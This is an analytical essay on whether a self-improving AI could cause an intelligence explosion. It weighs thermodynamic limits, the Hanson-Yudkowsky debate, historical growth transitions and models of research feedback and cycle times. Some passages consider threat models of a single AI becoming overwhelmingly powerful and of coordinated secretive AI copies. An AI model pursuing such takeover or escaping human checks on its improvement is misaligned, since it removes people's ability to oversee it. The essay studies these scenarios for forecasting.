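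1. An AI that improves itself has to gather information, store it, process it and erase some of it to make room for more.
2. All of these have a cost or a limit. Memory takes up space and energy, erasing information releases heat, and a set of data contains only so much information. Someone estimating how biased a coin is, for example, needs four times as many tosses to halve the error.
3. Information cannot come from nothing.
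4. An AI therefore cannot keep improving itself without limit, any more than a machine can run for ever without fuel.

Intelligence cannot improve without limit, because a finite supply of energy and matter cannot support infinite intelligence. But this counts against an intelligence explosion only if the explosion has to be infinite, or if the limits lie close to human ability, and Lawrence's physics supports neither claim. Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to far surpass humans, and people who expect growth to accelerate generally accept that it will stop somewhere. Heat engines also have physical limits, yet engineers raised their efficiency from below 1% in the early eighteenth century to around 60% in the best gas-fired power stations.

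The comparison also leaves out AI's inputs. A car without fuel would have to produce motion from nothing, whereas an AI company pays for electricity, chips and data in every round of improvement.

The premise that information cannot come from nothing has a more technical source in *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025). It describes a mathematical system in which the entropies of the individual variables always add up to the same total, and which exchanges no information with any observer. The paper postulates this isolation, along with the rule that the system maximises its entropy production. In the 2026 talk, Lawrence instead derives isolation from a requirement that the rules of the game refer to nothing outside it. He adds that he is not claiming reality must obey those rules.

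AI developers are not isolated in this way, because they collect data from users and run experiments. Even a system that takes in no new data can improve. DeepMind's AlphaZero program, presented in 2017, learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and within a day it was beating the best existing chess program. The rules already implied which moves were strong, but turning them into skill took a lot of computing. Computing uses energy, but no conservation law prevents a system from improving this way.

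Lawrence and the accelerationists both appeal to the idea that matter maximises its production of entropy. The accelerationists conclude that this favours ever greater intelligence, while Lawrence concludes that it limits intelligence. In his talk, Lawrence acknowledges that physicists dispute the principle of maximum entropy production, and says that one condition for it is that nothing outside drives the system. That would exclude a planet in sunlight and a data centre on the electricity grid. England's relation is about systems that are driven from outside, so his result and Lawrence's cover different cases. In *Information and Intelligence*, the slides for a talk in October, Lawrence (2026) asks whether perpetual motion and a superintelligence singularity are impossible for the same reason. The question is reasonable, but the answer depends on where the limits are.

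### Why heat cannot tell the trajectories apart

AI progress could keep accelerating, step up to a faster steady rate, or end in a burst that levels off. All three obey the second law, because in every case computers take in electricity and give off heat. Observing that they do so therefore cannot show which trajectory is happening.

Entropy production also depends on where an observer draws the boundary. A 100-megawatt data centre that releases its heat at room temperature produces about 340,000 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. If it runs on solar panels in a desert, and the observer includes the panels and the ground beneath them, it adds little entropy production because most of that sunlight would have turned into heat anyway. If it burns gas instead, it adds much more because the energy in the gas would otherwise have stayed underground. The AI system and its rate of improvement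 could be identical in both cases. This ambiguity also affects research on maximum entropy production. *On a necessary criterion* notes that some atmospheric studies that support the principle count only the energy that crosses the system's boundary.

Heat doesn't track useful computation either, since servers and electric heaters that draw the same power give off the same heat. A company can also get more out of the same electricity by finding better algorithms, so effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) can rise while electricity use stays constant. If AI systems doubled the efficiency of their own training in six months, then in three, then in six weeks, a data centre could draw a steady 100 megawatts throughout an intelligence explosion.

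Energy use could also rise sharply without an intelligence explosion. If a company built ten times as many data centres to serve an existing model to more customers, its electricity use would rise about tenfold, but the model would be no more capable.

### An illustrative calculation

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an observation should change our beliefs. We multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

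Suppose someone considers the three trajectories equally probable and then learns that AI's energy use is rising. They would have given this a probability of 0.95 under continued acceleration, 0.95 under a step up and 0.90 under a burst. Suppose they learn instead that the generation time (the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build) has kept falling over many generations. They would have given this a probability of 0.8 under continued acceleration, 0.2 under a step up and 0.05 under a burst.

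| Trajectory | Before either observation | After rising energy use | After a sustained fall in generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued acceleration | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Step up to a faster steady rate | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Burst that levels off | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Rising energy use barely helps to tell the trajectories apart. The likelihood ratio between continued acceleration and a burst is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, whereas for generation time it is 16. It would take about 51 independent observations of rising energy use to separate these two trajectories as well as the single observation about generation time does. Even more observations wouldn't separate continued acceleration from a step up, because rising energy use is equally likely under both. In practice the observations wouldn't be independent, since energy use that rises one year usually rises the next.

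The result for generation time depends on the assumed likelihoods. Generation time also falls at the start of a step up, so if the fall had lasted only a few generations, a likelihood of 0.5 for a step up might be fairer than 0.2. The probability of continued acceleration would then be 0.59 instead of 0.76. The contrast with energy use would remain, because almost any plausible likelihoods for energy use are close together.

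### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics does put a floor under the energy cost of some operations. A bit of memory can be in one of two states, 0 or 1. When a computer erases the bit, it puts it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever its state was before. Two possibilities become one, so the entropy of the memory falls, and the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin it comes to

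1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Erasing a terabyte of data must therefore release at least 23 billionths of a joule.

Chips use much more than this. At its full 350 watts, Nvidia's H100 card can perform roughly 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, which is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 120 million times the limit for one bit. Energy use per operation is of the same order of magnitude in Nvidia's newer B200 servers. But one arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip is only about 120,000 times above the limit. Lawrence said in the 2026 talk that modern computers operate billions of times above the limit, which is higher than either figure.

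Lawrence makes the same comparison for the brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and erases one bit each time, the limit for a year is about 90 joules. A real brain uses about 600 million joules a year, roughly 7 million times as much, which he rounds down to a million.

For chips, the gap leaves room for 17 to 27 more doublings in efficiency. If efficiency doubled every two years, computers would reach the limit in 34 to 54 years. If AI systems cut the doubling time to three months, they would reach it in about four to seven years. The Landauer limit therefore caps acceleration from better conventional chips, but it is too far away to rule out several years of explosive progress. It also doesn't limit how much a better algorithm can achieve with each operation.

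*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) explains that the heat exchange behind the Landauer limit is reversible in principle. A memory can absorb heat from its surroundings as it fills with random bits, and it releases that heat when it is cleared. Because the memory has finite capacity, the heat absorbed and the heat released must roughly cancel over a long period. The energy a computer permanently uses up goes into the irreversible parts of its operation, so the limit should not be treated as a minimum for electricity use. A reversible computer, which erases almost nothing, could in theory operate below the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

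Total power is a more immediate constraint if efficiency stops improving. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times humanity's energy use. If energy use grew tenfold every year, it would exceed that amount in less than four years.

### Cannell's argument from the brain

In 2023 Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that the physical limits are much closer. He was arguing against "foom", the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours, which he considers possible but unlikely.

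He starts from the fact that an AI's intelligence cannot exceed the product of its intelligence per operation, its operations per joule, and the number of joules it has. A sudden jump in intelligence by a factor of thousands or millions therefore requires a jump in at least one of these.

The thermodynamic part of the argument concerns operations per joule. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, using 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that the brain was about a million times less efficient than it could be. A brain a million times more efficient would use 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, only about 35 times the Landauer limit for erasing a single bit. But for each operation, the brain has to read a stored value, multiply by it and record the result.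 Cannell doubts that any conventional computer could do this reliably with so little energy. He thinks a reversible computer would have to be larger, make more errors or use exotic materials to be that efficient.

An AI could instead use more energy by taking over more hardware. Cannell answers that new chips take months or years to arrive. He put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day, and estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. If each new generation needs ten times as many operations as the last, the generation after human level would occupy all of those chips for about 12 days at the upper estimate. At the lower estimate, the next two generations together would take a little over a day. The argument against a jump within days therefore depends heavily on the training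 estimate. The stock of chips has also grown since 2023, so these times would now be shorter.

That leaves the intelligence gained from each operation. Cannell points out that nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and that separate lineages arrived at similar solutions. Researchers have since found the same kind of solution in artificial neural networks. He concludes that there is probably no radically better method left to find. This may be right, but the argument depends on how well evolution searched, not on thermodynamics.

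The brain's efficiency matters less for AI than the argument suggests, because an AI doesn't have to run on 10 or 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million human brains. It can waste most of that power and still do more computing than any single brain.

Critics objected, more fundamentally, that humans surpassed other animals in ability under the same physical limits. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, consists of the same kind of cells and uses about the same power per kilogram as other mammals' brains. Yet only humans built cities and computers. If the efficiency of brains ruled out a runaway gain in ability, it should have ruled out that one. Another reader pointed to the gap between an average person and Einstein, whose brain presumably performed no more operations per second.

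Cannell agrees that something like foom has happened once, with humans. He attributes it to language rather than a better brain, because language let people pass on what they had learned. He thinks this can happen only once, since a species either accumulates knowledge across generations or it does not. AI already learns from what humans have written down, so he expects no second transition of that kind.

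His critics doubt that language was the last step. Language transmits only a small part of what a person knows, and most of a great scientist's skill and intuition dies with them. An AI can be copied with everything it has learned, and it might one day merge what several copies have learned separately. The critics also note that the industrial revolution accelerated human progress again, long after language appeared and without any new kind of brain.

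The comparison with other animals defeats the thermodynamic part of Cannell's case, because it shows that a species can become far more capable without using energy more efficiently. It does not show that AI will make a similar gain in days, since humans took around ten thousand years just to get from farming to industry. Cannell's points about chips and training times still count against a takeoff within days, but they count much less against one that lasts several years, because companies could build new chip factories and power stations in that time.

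## Is AI improving AI the same kind of feedback as in earlier transitions?

Physics does not determine how fast a self-improving AI could develop, so people who want to predict its speed usually look to history. Earlier transitions are a good guide only if AI's feedback loop works roughly as theirs did. Robin Hanson, the economist who described history as a staircase of growth modes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argued about this in late 2008 in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

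Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Much of the difference came from which past events they considered comparable. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought only the origin of life was comparably large, and that even it couldn't be used to forecast growth rates.

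### What improves and what does the improving

Yudkowsky describes history in terms of optimisation, meaning any process that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce something that could carry a passenger, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a lot of optimisation.

In Yudkowsky's account, no process in the early universe built on its own successes. A star that burned unusually long did not pass its characteristics on to the next one. This changed with the first replicator, a molecule or set of molecules that made copies of itself. Suppose such a molecule had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming by accident, and then made ten billion copies. Someone examining molecules at random would then be ten billion times more likely to find one. He thinks the errors in the copies mattered more. Natural selection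 began because some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and errors in their own copies led to further improvements.

Human brains brought a second kind of optimisation. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, but people can pass on skills through language and writing, so their designs improve without genetic change. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

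Evolution and human invention both produced improvements, but the improver itself hardly changed in either case. The cats that evolution produced did not redesign it, and the people who invented science had the same brain structures as the first farmers. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to understand and rewrite its own code would be different because its improvements would also change the AI making them.

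He illustrates the effect with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Evolution and human brains are like the labourer pushing at a constant speed, while a self-improving AI would speed up as it went.

This contrast has exceptions. Sexual reproduction changed natural selection itself by letting it combine genes from two parents. Yudkowsky also considers cells and DNA, but admits that they are harder to fit into his categories. DNA, for example, stores genetic information more accurately, which improves the search for new designs, but it also makes many new designs possible. RSI would therefore be an extreme case of something that had already happened to a small degree.

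### Hanson's case for tested concepts

Hanson replies that every event is new in some respects, so we always have to decide which details to ignore, depending on the question. To predict growth, he would use concepts that economists have tested on many past cases, such as the size of an economy and the way innovations spread. In these terms, the arrival of humans, farming and industry were similar because each brought a sudden speed-up in growth. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue.

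He also derived a test from Yudkowsky's account. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought smaller jumps, and other innovations should have mattered much less.

Hanson finds little support for this in the record. He lists five major events in the fossil record: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single-celled organisms with complex cells, sexual reproduction in such organisms, and animals. Perhaps two of them changed how evolution works. Farming and industry later multiplied growth rates by about as much as the arrival of humans had, although neither brought a new kind of mind. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking appeared in several places without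 starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that industry took off once the economy was large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

Yudkowsky answers that population and output are poor measures of the speed of optimisation. Suppose a new type of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy. It may replace the old type, but the same prey will support fewer wolves, so the population will fall even though evolution has made progress. He would rather measure how quickly a better adaptation replaces an old one, although the fossil record rarely shows this.

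He also accepts that some innovations have enormous effects because they make many other innovations possible, even though they don't change the improver. In his account, settled farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Farm surpluses also supported specialists, who could spend their lives on one subject.

These replies protect Yudkowsky's theory, but they also mean the historical record provides little evidence for it. If ordinary innovations can matter as much as changes to the improver, and if growth rates don't show how fast optimisation is happening, almost any history would be consistent with the theory. Hanson asked how Yudkowsky could be confident in concepts that he couldn't connect to historical data. Yudkowsky said he was making only loose, qualitative predictions, which need less data. Hanson's test is also weak, because it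 relies on only a few jumps in growth and on poor figures for prehistory, but it counts against the view that only a change in the improver can cause a large speed-up.

### Innovations that leak

Past transitions differed in how far the first group to benefit got ahead of others. The form of life we know eliminated all trace of any rivals, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads over their neighbours.

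Hanson attributes this to how easily innovations spread. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy an improvement in the brains of early humans, but people could copy a neighbour's crops or steam engine. Hanson expects AI developers to copy each other too, particularly if they share standards and suppliers.

Hanson's example of a self-improving group that failed to get ahead is Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 it demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

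Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with Engelbart's computer mouse fails because the mouse could not design a better version of itself. People still had to do most of the work, so each improvement led to less than one further improvement of the same size. He suggests that the history of Engelbart's team might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about whether an AI's improvements would leak to other AI systems. Yudkowsky points out that people can't install a better algorithm in their own brains, but Hanson asks why other AIs couldn't use it. Carl Shulman considers a project that scans the brains of carefully chosen people who share an ideology and runs many copies of them in software. He argues that the copies would share aims, so they could cooperate and keep secrets far better than an ordinary company.

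Leaks matter more for who benefits from an intelligence explosion than for whether one happens. If ten companies copy each other's best methods, all of them may improve faster than any one would alone. Hanson expects widely available machine intelligence to make the world economy grow much faster. So AI could still cause a growth transition even if he is right that no single AI would take over.

### Can past growth rates carry over?

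A trend is easier to extend when its causes stay the same. In 2008, Yudkowsky was willing to extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2015 because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He would not extend it to a world where the engineers were AI systems that thought a million times faster than humans. He expected progress to speed up in such a world, but he couldn't say by how much.

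He also objected to predicting the same growth rate for very different inventions. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. But he saw no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to have the same effect, or to assume that it couldn't make the economy double faster than once a month. Hanson replied that his forecast was an average over innovations that nobody could yet identify. This resolves part of the disagreement, because an average can be correct even if individual inventions have very different effects. But the average is less useful once we know that the next innovation is RSI.

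Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or improve the basic way their brain works. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much faster than anything in human history.

Yudkowsky compares this with the Lucas critique in economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that a statistical relationship, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, may break down when a government tries to exploit it, because people change their behaviour. Economists therefore try to model the decisions behind the statistics. Yudkowsky similarly wants researchers to model how much ability an AI gains from each investment in its own thinking, and to use history to rule out some of these models.

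His argument makes it plausible that progress would speed up, but gives little indication of how much. *From AGI to ASI*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experimental results. Suppose that building a new AI system takes six months of thinking and four months of experiments, and that the two can't overlap. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the system still takes about four months to build, so progress is only two and a half times faster. A better researcher might also need fewer experiments, which would make the speed-up larger.

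An AI can also redesign itself and still stop improving. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb to solve problems and could apply those rules to each other. For example, it changed the rule "investigate extreme cases" into one about cases close to the extremes. Eurisko designed a fleet that won a championship in the space war game Traveller. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky considers Eurisko more recursive than evolution or human thought, and blames its failure on a lack of abstract understanding.

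Eurisko shows that a system can rewrite its own improver without causing an intelligence explosion. It also supports Hanson's point that an AI might be able to change any part of itself without knowing which changes would help. It is weaker evidence about current AI systems, which start with far more knowledge.

### What can hominid brains tell us?

Yudkowsky's argument would fail if improving intelligence became much harder at every step. For many problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. An AI facing such steeply diminishing returns would soon stop making noticeable progress.

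Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If selection pressure was about constant, improving brains cannot have become ten times harder between the two steps. He admits that this version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified".

In round numbers, brain volume rose from 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* 3 million years ago to 900 in *Homo erectus* 1.5 million years ago and 1,350 in modern humans. The two increases were equal and took about the same time, so these figures lie on a straight line. In terms of the wheelbarrow example, a constant push produced a constant speed. If an AI's push grew in proportion to its ability, its ability would grow exponentially. Hyperbolic growth would need something more, such as returns that rise with intelligence. So even if we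 accept the hominid argument, it supports a step up to fast exponential growth more directly than it supports hyperbolic growth.

One reason to doubt the argument is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky himself guessed that language led to politics, which increased the pressure to outwit rivals, and that people then came to prefer witty partners. If selection became ten times stronger as a result, two steps that took equal time could still differ tenfold in difficulty.

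Brain volume is also a poor measure of what people can do. People with modern-sized brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. *From AGI to ASI* attributes much of the more recent growth in human ability to culture and cooperation, which don't require any change in the brain. We can't tell from fossil skulls how much of the growth in ability came from better brains and how much from what people learned from each other.

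It is also unclear whether a step that was easy for evolution would be easy for an engineer. Evolution could enlarge a brain by extending its growth, which required no understanding of how the brain worked. AI developers can enlarge a neural network, but they have to pay for the extra computing and may need different methods to train it.

Finally, we would not be discussing our ancestors' brains if their evolution had stalled early on. Many other lineages may have met obstacles that ours happened to avoid, so the path to human intelligence may look easier to us than it would to someone who could see every lineage that started along it. Yudkowsky also considers this bias.

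The hominid record is therefore reasonable evidence that intelligence did not stall just below the human level, but much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could improve beyond it.

### All evolution as recursive improvement

Erden sees much less of a break between AI and what came before, and calls the reuse of working parts in evolution and technology recursive improvement. For example, if a mutation lengthens an animal's leg bones, its muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow in response, without needing separate mutations. Evolution can therefore change a complicated limb in one step. Eyes evolved partly by reusing light-sensitive cells that had served simpler purposes.

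Yudkowsky accepts most of this. He also thinks that each adaptation can make others possible, and that this alone can cause exponential growth. He and Erden disagree about what counts as recursion. Erden counts a growing collection of reusable parts, while Yudkowsky counts only changes to the process that finds new parts.

Some biologists think that the reuse Erden describes makes useful variations more likely, since a mutation can adjust a process that already works instead of building one from nothing. If so, the products of evolution have made evolution better at finding designs, even though its basic cycle of mutation and selection stayed the same. That would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the process doing the improving hardly changed.

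However, Erden's definition covers nearly every technology, so it gives no reason to expect AI to cause a larger jump than most other technologies did.

Erden also doubted that the AI systems of 2025 could take part in this process. When developers train a neural network on a new task, it often loses what it learned before, so it can't keep adding to its knowledge as an organism adds to its inherited processes. This forgetting is a serious problem for an AI that has to improve entirely by itself, but it matters less for RSI in the broad sense, because developers can store code, data and experimental results outside the network and use them to train its successor.

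### Three routes from human evolution

*From AGI to ASI* compares three routes of AI self-improvement with the ways humans became more capable. The genetic route covers changes to an AI's code, design or chips, and corresponds to biological evolution. The memetic route covers the reuse of what AI systems produce, including papers, proofs, software and training data, and corresponds to culture. In the cooperative route, AI systems specialise and use the time or computing they save for further improvement, as human societies did through the division of labour. Einstein, for example, could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days hunting and growing food, even with access to all earlier physics.

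Genetic evolution is slow in humans, so most of their advances in recent history came from culture and cooperation. AI developers can rewrite a program in minutes, and AI systems may increasingly do so themselves. *From AGI to ASI* therefore suggests that rewriting the program, the AI counterpart of genetic change, could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. This supports Yudkowsky's view of what would be new about recursive self-improvement (RSI).

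The routes are also more closely connected in AI. An AI system can write a paper about a better training method, and developers can use that method to build its successor, whereas a scientist doesn't get a better brain from reading a paper about the brain. The cooperative route is less developed so far, because groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and specialise only superficially.

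Unlike natural selection, AI development needs tests to determine whether a new system is an improvement. Organisms that are better at surviving and reproducing tend to leave more descendants, so nobody has to judge which designs are better. *From AGI to ASI* warns that AI self-improvement could stall if the tests don't improve as quickly as the systems, particularly once the systems can do things that humans can't easily check.

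Despite these parallels, the study finds no historical precedent for fitting a forecast of RSI. It describes both an explosion and an early slowdown as possible. A parallel with evolution can help us identify the available kinds of feedback, but not predict how strong they will be in AI or how quickly each cycle will run.

### Comparing the loops

The length of a feedback cycle can matter as much as the gain from it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,150 rounds. Those rounds took two minutes because some neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same gain per round but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

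Farming could not speed up in this way. Crops need a growing season, and the loop between population and technology requires children to grow up and have ideas of their own, which takes many years. RSI has no such biological minimum, although training and experiments take time, so there is good reason to think it could run faster than earlier loops. Each new AI system can also change the next round of research more directly than was possible in those loops, but only partially while human researchers still do much of the work.

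The cycle lengths in the table are rough, and they depend on what counts as one cycle.

| Loop | What is improved | What does the improving | Does the output feed back into the improver? | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators | Genes and the organisms they build | Natural selection | Rarely; sex is the clearest exception | Under an hour to decades for one generation; up to millions of years for a complex new design |
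| Brains | Ideas, skills and tools | Human brains, using language and later writing | Partly; knowledge helps people learn more, but the brain's design hardly changes | Minutes to years for an idea; about 25 years for a human generation |
| Farming | Crops, livestock and methods | Farmers | Indirectly; more food supports more people and more specialists | Usually a year for a crop; about 25 years for a human generation |
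| Industry | Machines and production methods | Engineers and workers, using existing machines | Partly; machine tools help to make better machine tools, but people design them | Months to decades |
| RSI | AI systems and the software, data and chips behind them | Human researchers and AI systems, or possibly AI systems alone | Yes; each AI system helps to build its successor, though human researchers stay much the same | Currently months for a new model; hours or days for some software changes |

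## What would a self-improving AI have to do to match the pattern?

Economists use the same type of equation to describe the feedback loops in farming, industry and AI research, although the three improve different things at different speeds. The equation gives the minimum strength of feedback needed for growth to keep accelerating.

### The condition for acceleration

The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

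Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant and r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(r−1). If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date. An r of 2 gives the exact hyperbola C/(t* − t), and other values above 1 give similar curves.

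A quantity that initially grows at a rate g reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)g) years. If g is 10% a year, this takes ten years when r is 2, twenty when r is 1.5 and a hundred when r is 1.1. The studies of population and economic output used the same equation with an exponent B equal to r − 1, so von Foerster's population curve has an r of about 2, and Roodman's preferred fit to world output has an r of 1.55.

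For AI, researchers usually start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ measures the gain from parallel effort. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows if the number of researchers is fixed.

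AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they get out of each unit of computing. With a fixed amount of computing C, research labour is C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, which raises the flow of ideas by 52%. Ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by 24%. Efficiency therefore grows 15% faster than before the doubling. If β were 0.8 instead, the growth rate would fall by 13% with each doubling.

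### More researchers or better ones?

This model covers only gains in efficiency. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but each one is no more able than before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a labour explosion. Ord suggests treating it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably involves improving both efficiency and intelligence.

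The distinction matters because having more researchers can't always make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

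Tadepalli instead divides research into many interdependent tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the output AI gets per unit of computing on the tasks it can do. An explosion driven by software alone requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more of the tasks, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Tadepalli's formula gives the maximum speedup from unlimited computing, assuming all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. With his estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another, research could run about six times as fast as with humans alone if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as fast if it could do 90%.

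If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks. Suppose a company's AI systems supply as much research labour as its human staff. Making the AI systems able to do every task would then at most double the company's research.

In symbols, suppose that a 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ%. Growth keeps accelerating only if

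λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If η is 1, the first inequality is the condition from the simpler model. The second allows an explosion even though AI never takes over every task, as long as the human-only share keeps shrinking fast enough.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter cycles

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the first doubling of some ability takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the nth 12/n, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and the growth is super-exponential. But the first ten doublings take 35 months, the first hundred take 62 and the first thousand take 90. The total time grows without limit, so the ability never reaches a singularity. If each doubling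 instead took half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3), all of them would fit into two years.

Ord's larger correction is that AI improves in steps rather than continuously, because a developer has to build and train a system before it can help with the next one. The howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also builds in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

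If every step takes the same time, a singularity is impossible. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build, and successive generations are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as able as the one before. The doubling time over those four years goes from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, and it keeps falling toward zero. But only a finite number of generations appear in any finite number of years, and each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability stays finite.

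Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements. When improvement comes in cycles, a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shorter and shorter parts.
- The gains from all the cycles add up without bound.

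Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the first cycle takes a month and the nth takes 1/n months. These times add up without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each cycle. Now suppose the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 months. The times add up to about 101 months, or a little over eight years. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in successive cycles would then be enough for a singularity, because those gains add up without limit.

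Super-exponential growth needs much less. The doubling time has to keep falling towards zero, but the generation time can stay the same if each cycle multiplies ability by more than the last one did. In the standard equations, super-exponential growth rarely avoids a singularity, but Ord concludes that it normally does once the cycles have a minimum length.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of shrinking generation times. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster and need two years to double computing speed. They then run on the faster computers, think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The third doubling takes six months and the fourth takes three. Computing speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

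Now suppose that designing and building a new computer always takes at least a month. The table compares the two cases, with times in months.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Time taken, no minimum | Total, no minimum | Time taken, one-month minimum | Total, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
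| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.38 | 47.63 | 1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.19 | 47.81 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes | just under 48 | 1 | 61.5 |

With the minimum, growth becomes exponential from the sixth doubling onwards. Speed then doubles every month, compared with every two years at the start, and so grows about 4,000-fold a year. Nobody could have told the two cases apart during the first five doublings, which illustrates why Ord warns against inferring a singularity from growth over a limited period.

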